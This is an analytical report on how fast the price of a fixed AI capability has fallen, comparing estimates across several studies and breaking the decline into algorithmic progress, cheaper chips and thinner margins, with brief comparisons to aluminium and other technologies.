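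Nuclear power does not always become more expensive, but its costs rose in the United States and France as those countries built more reactors, so b in the formula was negative. Koomey and colleagues think the main difference from solar panels is that factories make panels in huge numbers, while builders put up each reactor on its own site over many years. AI needs both manufacturing and construction, since chips come from factories but data centres and their power supplies are construction projects.

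### Aluminium after more than a century

Aluminium is a useful test of whether a mature, energy-intensive product ends up costing little more than its electricity. Smelters make it by passing a strong current through dissolved alumina, a powder refined from ore. The process has not fundamentally changed since the late nineteenth century, according to AlCircle's *Coal vs renewables*, and is among the most electricity-intensive in industry. Producers have therefore had more than a century to reduce their costs other than electricity.

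Even so, AlCircle, a trade publication, estimates that electricity and heat make up only 35–45% of the cost of smelting. Alumina and other raw materials make up another 30–35%. SMM's *Dry Season Looms* (2025) reports that aluminium sold in China for about 21,457 yuan a tonne in November 2025, of which about 5,400 yuan, or a quarter, was profit. The table applies that profit margin to AlCircle's figures.

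| Component | Share of cost | Share of price at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | 35–45% | 26–34% |
| Alumina and other raw materials | 30–35% | 22–26% |
| Labour, maintenance, transport and compliance | 20–35% | 15–26% |
| Profit | – | 25% |

The last column is only a rough guide. The cost split varies by country, and November 2025 was a good month, when every working smelter in China could make a profit. In a bad month the margin could vanish, and electricity's share of the price would rise to its share of the cost, which is still less than half.

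Electricity has not come to dominate the cost of making aluminium, partly because alumina is also a traded commodity whose price can rise as well as fall. The average cost of making aluminium in China fell by 23.3% in the year to December 2025, according to SMM's *China's Aluminum Industry Cost to Fall in January* (2026). Over the long run, aluminium has become only about 2% cheaper a year, so cheaper inputs probably caused most of this drop. Part of the price of alumina covers the energy used to refine it, so energy's share of the cost would be higher across the whole supply chain.

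The electricity bill depends on how much electricity a smelter uses and its price. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* cites a theoretical minimum of 6.34 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. AlCircle reports that the world's smelters made 73.8 million tonnes in 2025 using up to 950 terawatt-hours, or up to about 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Better smelters could therefore at most halve the electricity used per kilogram, and real ones will save less than that.

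The price of electricity can change a smelter's power bill by more. The Aluminum Association, the industry's American trade group, says a new smelter needs a contract of 10 to 20 years at about $40 per megawatt-hour, while technology companies are committing to $115 or more for AI data centres. The electricity for a tonne of aluminium costs about $520 at the first price and about $1,500 at the second. The minimum cost set by electricity can therefore rise when another industry is willing to pay more for the same power.

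### Forecasting the parts separately

These histories suggest forecasting costs by component instead of fitting one curve to the total. A forecaster can list the components, estimate how fast each gets cheaper with experience, if at all, and calculate each one's future share of the total cost. In the invented example below, a product costs $100 and has three components.

| Component | Fall in cost per doubling | Cost now | Cost after ten doublings | Share after ten doublings |
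|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-made equipment | 20% | $70 | $7.50 | 25% |
| Construction on site | 5% | $20 | $12 | 41% |
| Energy | 0% | $10 | $10 | 34% |
| Total | | $100 | $29.50 | 100% |

Equipment falls from 70% of the cost to 25%, and construction, which began at 20%, becomes the largest part. The cost after ten doublings is $29.50, but a single curve fitted to the first three would have given a learning rate of 14% and a forecast of $21.

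The rates in the second column are forecasts, and the histories show several ways they could be wrong. Engineers may reach a limit on improvement, as they did with the efficiency of American coal plants, or they may redesign the product to avoid an expensive material, as battery makers did with nickel and cobalt. A component can also get more expensive with experience, as reactors did in France. The zero rate for energy is only a starting assumption, because energy's cost depends on how much the product uses and what other buyers will pay for it.

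## How fast the price of a given AI capability has fallen

Estimates made since 2024 of how fast inference costs have fallen range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers priced the cheapest model that can do a job or the whole range of models on sale.

### Putting a price on a test score

Researchers measure the price of a fixed AI capability by choosing a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and finding, for each date, the cheapest model that had reached that score by then. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time, and its slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

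In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The first version of GPT-4 scored 33% on it, and the table lists the models that successively lowered the price of that score.

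| Released | Model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Cottier and colleagues fitted a line that falls 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives about 26-fold a year. Almost all of the fall came in the first 14 months, and the price dropped by one cent in the next seven, so neither figure describes the path well. The threshold is also low, because guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score about 25%.

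Newer models complicate the method because they can reason for longer and score higher, so one model has many possible scores at many costs. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes each model by a function s(x), the score it reaches when a user spends x on it. The inverse, s⁻¹(S), is the spending needed to reach a score S. In this notation, the fixed-capability price at time t is

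P(S, t) = the smallest s⁻¹(S) among all models available at time t

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition, the price of a correct answer instead of a score, which accounts for failed attempts. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a correct answer costs c/p on average. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time therefore costs 5 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 4.4 cents. This assumes that recognising a correct answer costs nothing, which is realistic for a maths exam but often not for other work.

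### The thirteenfold estimate

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit. The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter from 2023, which compounds to about a thirteenfold drop each year.

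Roodman and Bye (2026) report in the summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that costs fell by 39–43% a quarter on game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and by 50–52% a quarter on maths problems (16- to 19-fold a year). They also say that coarser evidence extends the thirteenfold rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. They consider their numbers reasonably representative but warn against treating them as exact.

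In one example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The price fell 725-fold, or more than eightyfold a year, which is far from typical.

The price of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches it. Two years later, the cost falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

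This slowdown greatly changes long-range forecasts. Suppose a task costs $100 when a model can first do it, and the annual rate of decline slows evenly between those two figures over two years, then stays at 4.7-fold. The task costs about 29 cents after two years and 6 cents after three. A steady thirteenfold annual fall gives 59 cents and 5 cents, so the forecasts nearly agree at three years. After five years, the steady rate gives a cost about a tenth of what the slowing rate gives. Extending the thirteenfold average far into the future assumes that old capabilities keep getting cheaper as fast as the average one did, but Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows.

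They also say AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These must be ratios of exponential rates, because dividing AI's 13-fold annual price fall by 18 would mean that batteries had become more expensive. On that basis, DNA sequencing got about 47% cheaper a year, computing 35%, batteries 13% and electricity 5%.

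| Technology | Fall per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

The figure for computing is close to the 36% a year that Lafond and colleagues found for memory chips over 37 years. AI prices have fallen unusually fast so far, but the record covers at most five years, which were AI's first on sale. The other technologies kept up their slower rates for decades.

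Benjamin Dichter finds an even faster decline over the past year in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which CatalystNeuro posted in August 2026. Using costs per task measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis, he finds that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

### Five- to tenfold on three benchmarks

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a slower fall. They recovered old token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. Then they fitted

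ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + ε

where t is time in years, ε is the error, and logit(score) means ln(score/(1 − score)) with the score written as a fraction. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a given score. If it is −1.67, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

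Their main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about the test would have no reason to choose it.

| Benchmark | Data points | Fall per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

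A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software data are compatible with no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues summarise their results as a five- to tenfold fall a year, but only the science and maths results give it much support. When they included every model, the three rates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

The regression uses a single β₂ for all scores, although prices fell at different rates across them. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond results into score bands, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits the slowdown that Roodman and Bye describe, because models had only recently reached the high scores, while the low scores had been reached earlier and were already cheap to achieve.

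### The older figures

In 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the cost of equivalent performance falls about tenfold a year, and Altman gave the same rate three months later. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fits that rate. In data from Cottier and colleagues, it fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, a little over tenfold a year.

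The other is the range of 9- to 900-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues reported in March 2025. The price of matching GPT-3.5's score on a coding test fell slowest, and the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. The fastest rate is based on four models released within seven months, so annualising turns a 60-fold drop into a rate near 1,000-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues noted that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist.

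The earlier study measured the price per token but ignored how many tokens a model needed. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for token use and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Roodman also counted the full cost of each answer and extended the data into 2026. Both newer results are close to the tenfold rule, but neither supports a sustained rate of decline of several hundredfold.

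### What happened to prices across the market

A fixed-capability price tracks only the cheapest model with that capability at any given time. To describe the rest of the market, economists use a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product and then how the price changes when the features stay the same. Statistical agencies have used this method for computers, which also improve too quickly for a direct price comparison.

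Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, applied it to OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They rebuilt its weekly sales from archived web pages and the site's own data, for February 2024 to October 2026. Their data cover 451 products from 41 developers. Slightly simplified, their equation is

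ln(price) = b·(capability) + c·(speed, context window and other features) + (effect of the week) + error

The regression's features include capability and context window. Capability is a single number that a statistical model computes from many benchmark scores, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The regression gives more weight to models that process more tokens. The effect of the week is the part of the price that the features do not explain, and its change over time is the quality-adjusted price change.

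This index fell by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, mainly because new models offered more capability per dollar. Very little of the fall came from sellers cutting the price of an existing model. When Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with itself, prices fell by 14% a year, but they rose by about 11% a year when the versions were weighted by use. Two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised.

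The average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year because they spent most of the potential savings on better models. If they had kept buying the same quality, the price per token would have fallen by about 71% a year.

Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute found a slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). He matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. His main index fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The models' average list price rose slightly over this period, so the entire decline came from their rising capability. Zhu also cites an OECD index covering text, images and other media, which fell by about 80% in the 22 months to January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year.

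Part of the gap between these two indices comes from weighting. Zhu gives unused and popular models the same weight because public sources do not record spending on every model. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, he found that weighting by tokens raised the measured fall from 7-fold to about 22-fold a year. Both rates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that his main index understates how fast prices fell for the models developers used most. Zhang and colleagues also included 2024, when prices fell steeply.

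A price index that doesn't adjust for quality can mislead. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three tiers and found that list prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, with no clear trend for flagship models. But Du defined the tiers partly by price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, which hides some of the decline.

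The table converts all of these rates to the number of times cheaper a price becomes each year.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens, at equal performance | To 2024 | 10 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens, at a set score | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer, two maths tests | To early 2025 | 3 and 25 |
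| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test, at a set score | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| Roodman | A question, at a set score | 2023–2026 | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | A task, at a set score | Year to August 2026 | 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues, index | Tokens, adjusted for quality | February 2024 – October 2026 | 3.4 |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for quality | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Du | Tokens, economy and middle tiers | 2020–2026 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
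| Zhang and colleagues, average paid | Tokens of any quality | February 2024 – October 2026 | 1.2 |

The rates of price decline for a fixed score are the relevant ones for the spread of dangerous capabilities, and the better estimates are between about 5 and 13. The marketplace figures are more informative about what ordinary customers spend.

### Tokens per answer

Studies that track the price per token don't account for changes in the number of tokens an answer takes. That number rose after late 2024, when companies began selling models that reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason they find slower price declines than Cottier and colleagues do. The indices by Zhu and by Zhang and colleagues also track the price per token, so the quality-adjusted price per completed task may have fallen more slowly than either index.

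Zhu tried to measure the price per task directly and could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had published each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so he does not treat his result as evidence against the thirteenfold estimate.

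The largest gap in the evidence concerns long tasks. Roodman used exam questions and puzzles, which have short, checkable answers. Repairing software is closer to what a cyberattack involves, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for it and could not rule out that the price had stayed flat. The price of such work might have fallen as fast as the price of exam answers, but nobody has yet shown this with good data.

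### Small models and leaked questions

A developer can train a small model to match a large model's score on exam questions without making it as useful. Data from Cottier and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. They followed 21 combinations of benchmark and score, and in nine of them the cheapest model at the end was Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Phi 4 was not the cheapest at the end of any of the four series based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

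However, specialised small models cannot explain most of the fall. The price of matching GPT-4's quality, as measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, still dropped from $37.50 to 7 cents per million tokens in less than 19 months. Votes are an imperfect measure because a pleasant style can win them, but a model cannot memorise the answers.

The questions in ordinary benchmarks can end up in the text that developers use to train models. Later models can then score higher by memorising answers, without being more capable, so the price of a given score falls faster than the price of the capability it is meant to measure. To test for this, Zhu checked whether each benchmark behaved differently for models released in different years, after allowing for the models' overall capability. Six of the nine benchmarks he could test this way behaved differently. Leaked questions would produce that pattern, but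 so could other differences between generations of models.

He then rebuilt his capability scale without those six. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the gaps between them changed, and the price index depends on those gaps. His main estimate of the price decline fell from 40% a year to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Under two other ways of handling measurement error, the estimate fell from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%, differences too large to attribute to chance.

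Nobody has published the same test for the thirteenfold estimate. One of the estimate's benchmarks is FrontierMath, according to *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese news site Huxiu. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems secret, which makes leaks less likely. Costs fell faster on maths benchmarks than on others, whereas they should have fallen more slowly if leaks explained much of the drop.

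### List prices and prices paid

Almost all of these studies use standard list prices, which leave out the cheaper rates for repeated text and for jobs that can wait, and the discounts that large customers negotiate privately. The prices customers paid fell faster than list prices if discounts grew over time, and more slowly if discounts shrank. OpenRouter's data avoid part of this problem because its customers pay the list price plus a small fee, but they exclude chatbot subscribers and large companies with contracts.

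The cheapest model may also have few customers. In a typical week, the ten best-selling versions on OpenRouter received 88% of spending on paid models. Customers may stay with an expensive model because it is more reliable or because switching takes work. If they do, they save nothing when the fixed-capability price falls.

The price customers pay can also differ from the provider's cost. In a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, and he expected the decline to look much flatter if the losses were added to the price. Nobody has made that calculation for the thirteenfold estimate. Adding the losses would slow the measured decline only if they had grown relative to prices, because a constant subsidy of, say, 30% lowers every price in the series by the same proportion.

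### The choice of starting date

New models arrive at irregular intervals, so a short series can give very different rates of decline depending on where it begins and ends. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered his data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. Starting the index in February 2025 instead of January leaves out the first drop and lowers the rate of decline from 40% a year to 35%.

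The end date can distort the estimated rate just as much. An earlier version of Zhu's paper ran to August 2026 and reported a fall of 52% a year. He had taken the August prices from live web pages and the earlier prices from archived pages, which lacked many of the models on the live pages. The median price change from July to August was zero for models listed in both months, so he removed August and published the resulting lower rate.

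Zhu's main index did not fall between January and July 2026, but its margin of error runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, which is too wide to show that prices have stopped falling. Prices at the cheapest end of the market kept falling during this period. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna brought the cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond down to 0.04 cents a question.

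## What drove the fall, and whether an experience curve fits it

Most of the fall in the price of a given AI capability seems to have come from software, meaning ways to get an equally good answer from less computation. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins supplied the rest. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so the cost of an answer is roughly

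cost per answer = parameters used per token × cost of using one parameter × tokens per answer

In an early version of their price analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided software improvements into those that reduce the number of parameters and those that make each parameter cheaper to use. Developers can also cut costs by making answers shorter.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

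A developer can make up for having fewer parameters by training the model on more text. Researchers describe this exchange with a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs. A common form is

error = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. The error measures how badly the model predicts text. Training a small model for longer costs more once, but every later answer is cheaper.

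The amount of text needed to make up for a smaller model rises quickly. If α and β are both 0.3 and the two terms start out equal (invented but realistic values), a model half as large needs 2.4 times as much text to reach the same error, and a model a quarter as large needs 11 times as much. At about a tenth of the size, the parameter term alone equals the whole original error, so no amount of text is enough.

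Better training data and model designs change the constants, which moves this limit. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the combined progress. They trained a family of small reference models and used them to work out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's scores. They define the given model's density as that size divided by its actual size. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

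Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, the highest density available doubled every 3.3 months, an increase of about 12-fold a year. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024 matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

A 12-fold yearly fall in parameters would explain nearly all of the 13-fold fall in price that Roodman and Emberson found. But the density figure probably overstates the saving, because it covers only the densest model at each date and relies on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. It also leaves out the number of tokens, so a small model that needs a long chain of reasoning to match a large one looks cheaper than it is.

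Developers can also shrink a model by distillation, training a small model to imitate the output of a large one. Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), gives this as a leading reason small models keep catching up, since a large model can write out good reasoning for a small one to copy. Xiao and colleagues reported in December 2024 that distilled models usually had a lower density than the originals, meaning they lost more ability than their smaller size would explain. But developers had only just begun to sell models that reason at length, so the finding may have little bearing on distilled reasoning.

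### Cheaper ways to run a model

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token does a fifteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token. The saving at equal quality is smaller, because the dense model would probably give better answers.

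Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models in November 2025 and found that mixture-of-experts models usually gave the best value at medium and high levels of spending. Dense models were better value for the easiest work, but their scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond levelled off at around 60%. The researchers suspect that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. They also caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

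Lower precision makes each parameter cheaper to use. Developers have commonly stored a parameter as a 16-bit number, but a model often works nearly as well with 8 bits or even 4. Halving the bits halves the data the chip reads for each token, and on a chip with suitable circuits it can also double the speed of the arithmetic. Going from 16 bits to 4 can therefore reduce the cost of a token to as little as a quarter, though the model loses some accuracy.

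Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through a large model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses together. It keeps them up to the first mistake and then adds one token of its own. If each guess is right with probability q, independently of the others, a round of k guesses produces on average

(1 − q^(k+1)) / (1 − q)

tokens. Four guesses that are each right 80% of the time give 3.4 tokens per pass. If each guess costs 5% as much as a pass through the large model, the output per unit of cost rises 2.8-fold. The gain depends on the chip having arithmetic to spare while it waits for data from memory, and it shrinks when the chip is already serving many users at once.

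### Shorter reasoning

The number of tokens per answer can also fall when developers train models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, almost nine times fewer. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so Denain estimates that the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

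The example also shows why the gains from these methods do not simply multiply. A stronger model may need fewer tokens because it does more work on each one, while a smaller model may need more tokens to make up for being less capable. Neither Denain nor Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much each method contributed on its own.

### Separating software from chips and margins

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of software as a whole by removing the other causes of the price fall. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so companies that host these models compete on price and should not be able to charge much more than their costs. Changes in open-weight prices should therefore mostly reflect changes in chips and software.

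To remove the effect of chips, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that a given amount of computing performance gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. They attributed the rest of the fall in open-weight prices to algorithmic progress. Where prices had fallen faster across all models than across open-weight models alone, they attributed the difference to thinner margins.

| Cause | Yearly factor, science (GPQA Diamond) | Yearly factor, mathematics (Mock AIME) |
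|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On the science questions, algorithmic progress accounts for 70% of the fall, chips for 21% and margins for 9%. On the mathematics questions, algorithmic progress accounts for 48%, chips for 15% and margins for 37%. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, which converts factors that multiply into amounts that add.

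Tadepalli (2026) has since used the science figure to forecast how fast AI research might speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Over five years, the low end compounds to about ninefold and the high end to about 14,000-fold. Even this interval covers only the scatter in 35 price observations, and leaves out any uncertainty about the 30% figure for chips or the soundness of the method.

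One assumption is that the price of an open-weight model follows the cost of running it. But a host might charge extra for speed, or sell at a loss to attract customers. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest host for each model, which reduces the effect of speed premiums but makes it more likely that some of the prices were below cost.

The estimate for margins also assumes that open and closed models improved equally fast, which the table gives reason to doubt. A company charges the same price per token whether the customer asks about science or mathematics, so thinner margins should have cut the cost of both tests by a similar factor. The method gives a factor of 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. Different models led on the two tests, which may explain some of the gap, but closed models may also have improved faster than open ones at mathematics, and the method would count that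 as a thinner margin.

The figure for chips may be too low, because it measures only arithmetic, while inference also depends heavily on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, about 1.8 times the 2.6-fold growth in its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. If the same ratio held in 2024 and 2025, and chip prices did not rise to match, the software factor would drop from 3.2 to about 1.8.

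The choice of models matters even more. Including every open-weight model, rather than only those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, lowers the software factor to 0.85 for science (90% interval 0.43 to 1.70) and 1.9 for mathematics. A factor below 1 means that the same score took more computation each year. Leaving out the beaten models makes the fall steeper because it can remove any model except the earliest. The threefold figure therefore describes the best new releases, and the average release did much worse.

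Other methods also give a wide range. In their LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues compared the current prices of old and new open-weight models, all running on current chips, and found progress of 3- to 12-fold a year. They didn't account for the number of tokens per answer, which probably raised the result. But hosts also run old models with current software, so the comparison left out some of the savings.

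Tadepalli combines the threefold figure with three estimates based on other kinds of evidence. According to one, the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. For another, researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. Nearly all of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Changes that help at any size contributed only about 9% a year. The combined estimate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Training differs from inference, so these figures are only an indirect check, but they make a software factor well below three quite plausible.

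### Savings that developers can make only once

Several of these savings have a limit. A number cannot take up less than one bit, so a developer who has already cut from 16 bits to 4 can gain at most another factor of four. Margins cannot stay below zero unless investors keep covering the losses. Gundlach and colleagues point out that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress may continue.

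The table shows how large the savings with the clearest limits could be for a hypothetical provider. The provider keeps half its price as margin, stores parameters in 4 bits, does not yet use speculative decoding, and sells a model whose output is nine-tenths reasoning.

| Source | What limits it | Largest further saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | One bit per parameter | 4-fold |
| Thinner margins | The provider's costs | 2-fold |
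| Speculative decoding | Wrong guesses and spare arithmetic | About 3-fold |
| Shorter reasoning | The length of the answer itself | 10-fold |
| All four multiplied | | About 240-fold |

These figures are very generous, since no model is likely to keep its abilities with one-bit parameters and no reasoning. Even so, a 240-fold reduction would take only about four years at the rate of 3.7-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for software and margins together on science questions. Any further fall would have to come from cheaper chips, smaller models, or methods not in the table.

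New methods may well arrive. Tadepalli notes that researchers can find each idea only once and have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. But the same is true in any field, and the price of computer memory still fell by about a third a year for nearly four decades. Gundlach and colleagues mention that models that generate many tokens in parallel could bring further savings. Because existing methods have limits, continued progress depends on finding new ones, and past prices can't tell us how many will be found.

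There is some evidence that progress has already slowed for certain kinds of work. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best score a model could get when running the whole test cost less than a fixed amount. On GPQA Diamond, scores under a tight budget levelled off, and much of the continuing improvement came from models that cost more to run. On mathematics and software repairs, cheap models kept improving almost as fast as expensive ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that those two subjects benefited more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and can improve it without making it larger.

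### How small a useful model can be

The largest open question is how far models can shrink. Denain thinks models below a certain number of parameters probably cannot do general work as agents, however well they are distilled. Denain also observes that heavily distilled models tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks and do unusually well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the fall in price. Denain still considers a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year a fair rough estimate, but thinks it might slow.

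The need to store facts may also limit how small a model can be. A model cannot work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out an arithmetic problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing one year from the last five centuries takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion such dates would need at least 4.5 billion parameters, and better training could not reduce that number much.

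Li tested this with about 1,300 questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models scored hardly better than older ones of the same size. The yearly improvement was about a tenth of what the density law predicts, and it could have been zero. Li concludes that the law holds for skills such as reasoning, which developers can pack into fewer parameters, but not for facts.

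Li is the sole author, and the way Li chose the questions may explain part of the result. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions on which accuracy rises with model size. The distinction between skills and facts is still plausible, and it fits the results under a tight budget, since graduate-level science depends more on stored knowledge than competition mathematics does.

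Token prices could keep falling even if a model's size limits how many facts it can store. Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token. A model could therefore store its knowledge in a large set of parameters and use only a few of them for each token, although the provider would still have to pay for the memory that holds them all. A small model can also look facts up in a database or on the web, though this uses more input tokens.

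### Learning rates for AI

With estimates of how fast prices fall, it is easy to calculate a learning rate for AI. If the price falls at a steady logarithmic rate m, and cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, Sahal's identity gives b = m/r, and

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−m/r)

Zhang and colleagues' quality-adjusted price index fell 71% a year, so m is −ln(0.29), or 1.24. Choosing what to count as production is harder.

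An obvious candidate is tokens. The marketplace OpenRouter, which supplied the data for that index, processed 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026. That is a rise of about 13,700-fold in 2.65 years, so

r = ln(13,700) / 2.65 = 3.59

which means 36-fold growth a year. (When weekly output grows steadily, the cumulative total soon grows at the same rate.) Then b = 1.24/3.59 = 0.345, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.345), or 21%.

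This is almost exactly the 20% that Wright's successors found in many industries, but the match depends on the measure of production. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With that growth rate, r is ln(3.3), or 1.19, b is 1.04, and the learning rate is 51%.

The table adds two more measures and shows the result if the price falls thirteenfold a year, the rate Roodman and Emberson found for a fixed score. The figure for research staff is Tadepalli's estimate for the leading AI companies.

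| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Learning rate if prices fall 71% a year | Learning rate if prices fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 36-fold | 21% | 39% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 43% | 69% |
| Computing capacity | 3.3-fold | 51% | 77% |
| Research staff | 2.4-fold | 63% | 87% |

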